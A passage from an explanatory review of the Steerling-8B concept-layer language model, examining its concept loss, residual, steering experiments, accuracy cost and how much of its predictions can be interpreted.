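Nine people also tried to name 100 of the concepts from lists of typical words. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of different concepts with similar labels. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of words, but the test did not measure what Steerling-8B later learned to associate with each name.

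### How the layer splits a prediction

The concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the output. It divides the final hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has a learned vector, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1. Another 101,196 concepts work the same way but have no labels, so training determines what they represent. The residual is whatever the named and unlabelled concepts leave out. Because the output layer is linear, each token's output score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual.

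The decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden state, which the layer passes on unchanged in the finished model. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state just as exactly into arbitrary vectors and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact decomposition can still tell a person almost nothing if the model relies mostly on the residual. They therefore drop the residual at random during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

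The named scores get their meaning from a separate concept loss. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so the model first computes the probability that it occurs at least once among the masked tokens:

chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × ... × (1 − kₙ)

Here k₁ to kₙ are the concept's scores at each masked token. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chunk probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45 if the chunk has the label and −log 0.36 = 1.02 if it doesn't. The labels are positive-only, so nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled concepts are absent, but the formula treats them as absent. If the labelling network overlooked a concept and Steerling-8B detects it, the formula therefore counts the detection as an error.

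The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts accurately, because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts to each of its test chunks. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

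### How much passes outside the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the model after its main training. It is the share of the token score, in absolute size, that comes from the named and unnamed concepts together. They give no separate figure for the named ones. Two invented predictions of the word "striker" show why that matters:

| Source of the token score | First prediction | Second prediction |
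|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, such as "football" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Concept contribution | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the first case, a person could read off about a third of the reason for the prediction, and in the second, hardly any of it. The average for Steerling-8B is consistent with either case. Contributions can also cancel out. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 0.91, even though the total is just the residual's 1.

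The model seems to need information in the residual. When the researchers removed the residual from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%.

Leakage is also possible, because the named scores are graded, like those of the two birds. Madsen and colleagues note that a score for "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. To limit this, they often replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, then phase this out in a second stage so that the model learns to use its own predictions. None of their four interpretability measures tests for such hidden information. The closest one measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and lower values are better. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage and rose to 2.86 after training on instructions.

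### Do the words match the names?

For each concept, the researchers listed the tokens that its vector makes most likely. Mistral then rated how well the list matched the concept's name and description on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a good match with some noise. Steerling-8B averaged 3.73 after pre-training and 3.77 after the second stage.

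Mistral also tagged the text and named the concepts, so it is not an independent judge. The evidence would be more convincing if people who had not seen the names could work them out from the tokens, as the nine people did with words from the training text.

No pre-training loss directly rewards this match. It probably arises because the model often receives the vectors of a chunk's labelled concepts while it predicts the missing words. Training can then adjust the vector for "football" to make football words more likely. In a smaller model, phasing out the labelled concepts during pre-training left the rating near 2.6 instead of 3.7, which fits this explanation. The second stage includes a loss that ties concepts to their typical words, but the rating rose by only 0.04.

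### What happens when someone edits a concept

If a concept's vector represents the concept it is named after, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts. Mistral rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the text.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
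|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after pre-training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pre-training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept vector added, after pre-training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Concept vector added, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Editing has the expected effect on average, and the effect is stronger than that of asking for the concept in the prompt, but the text is worse. After pre-training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength.

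The improvement in the second stage came partly from training the model for this kind of edit. In four short phases, the researchers added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using its typical words. This training makes the control more useful, but it also makes the result weaker evidence that the model relies on the concept when processing ordinary text, because a model can learn to respond to an added vector without having relied on that concept before.

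Removing a concept is less precise. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" made publishing words less likely, but it also made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The researchers avoid this by applying the reduction only to the tokens that the vector favours. This works around the underlying problem that the vector also affects words with no clear connection to its name.

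### The accuracy cost

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. They tested this by training smaller models with and without the layer, including both ordinary left-to-right models and ones that fill in masked tokens. They describe the comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the planned training budgets span only a factor of 17 without the layer and 31 with it.

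Within that range, the loss of the models with concepts fell slightly faster as compute increased. This may only be because the smallest of these models started at a disadvantage, since the concept layer makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

No ordinary model of Steerling-8B's size has been trained on the same data, so the concept layer's effect on performance at 8 billion weights is unknown. Steerling-8B can only be compared with other open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six of those models averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after training on instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five other models averaged 45.4%. Differences in data and compute could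 explain much of either gap.

### The last step and the layers before it

An explicit concept layer can still produce more contributions than a person can read. After the second stage, Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a 100-token answer can involve 16,000 separate contributions. The developers add these up over each chunk and list the largest. This list is short enough to read, but it leaves out the many small contributions that may together determine a word.

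Only the last step remains readable. For the word "striker", a person can see how much "football" added to the score and calculate what the score would be without it. The last step doesn't show why "football" was active, because 32 ordinary layers computed that. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

They offer a partial view of those earlier layers by estimating which input words mattered. Their method, integrated gradients, moves each word's vector in small steps from the mask token to the actual word and adds up the effect on the output. They argue that this suits Steerling-8B because training has taught it what a masked word means. That is true of the two end points, but the steps between them are blends of a mask and a word, which are not in the training data. Even a perfect estimate would identify only the influential words, not how the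 layers combined them into a score for "football". The same limit applies to the bird classifier, whose weights for beak colour and body size are easy to read, while the network that turns pixels into "yellow beak" is not.
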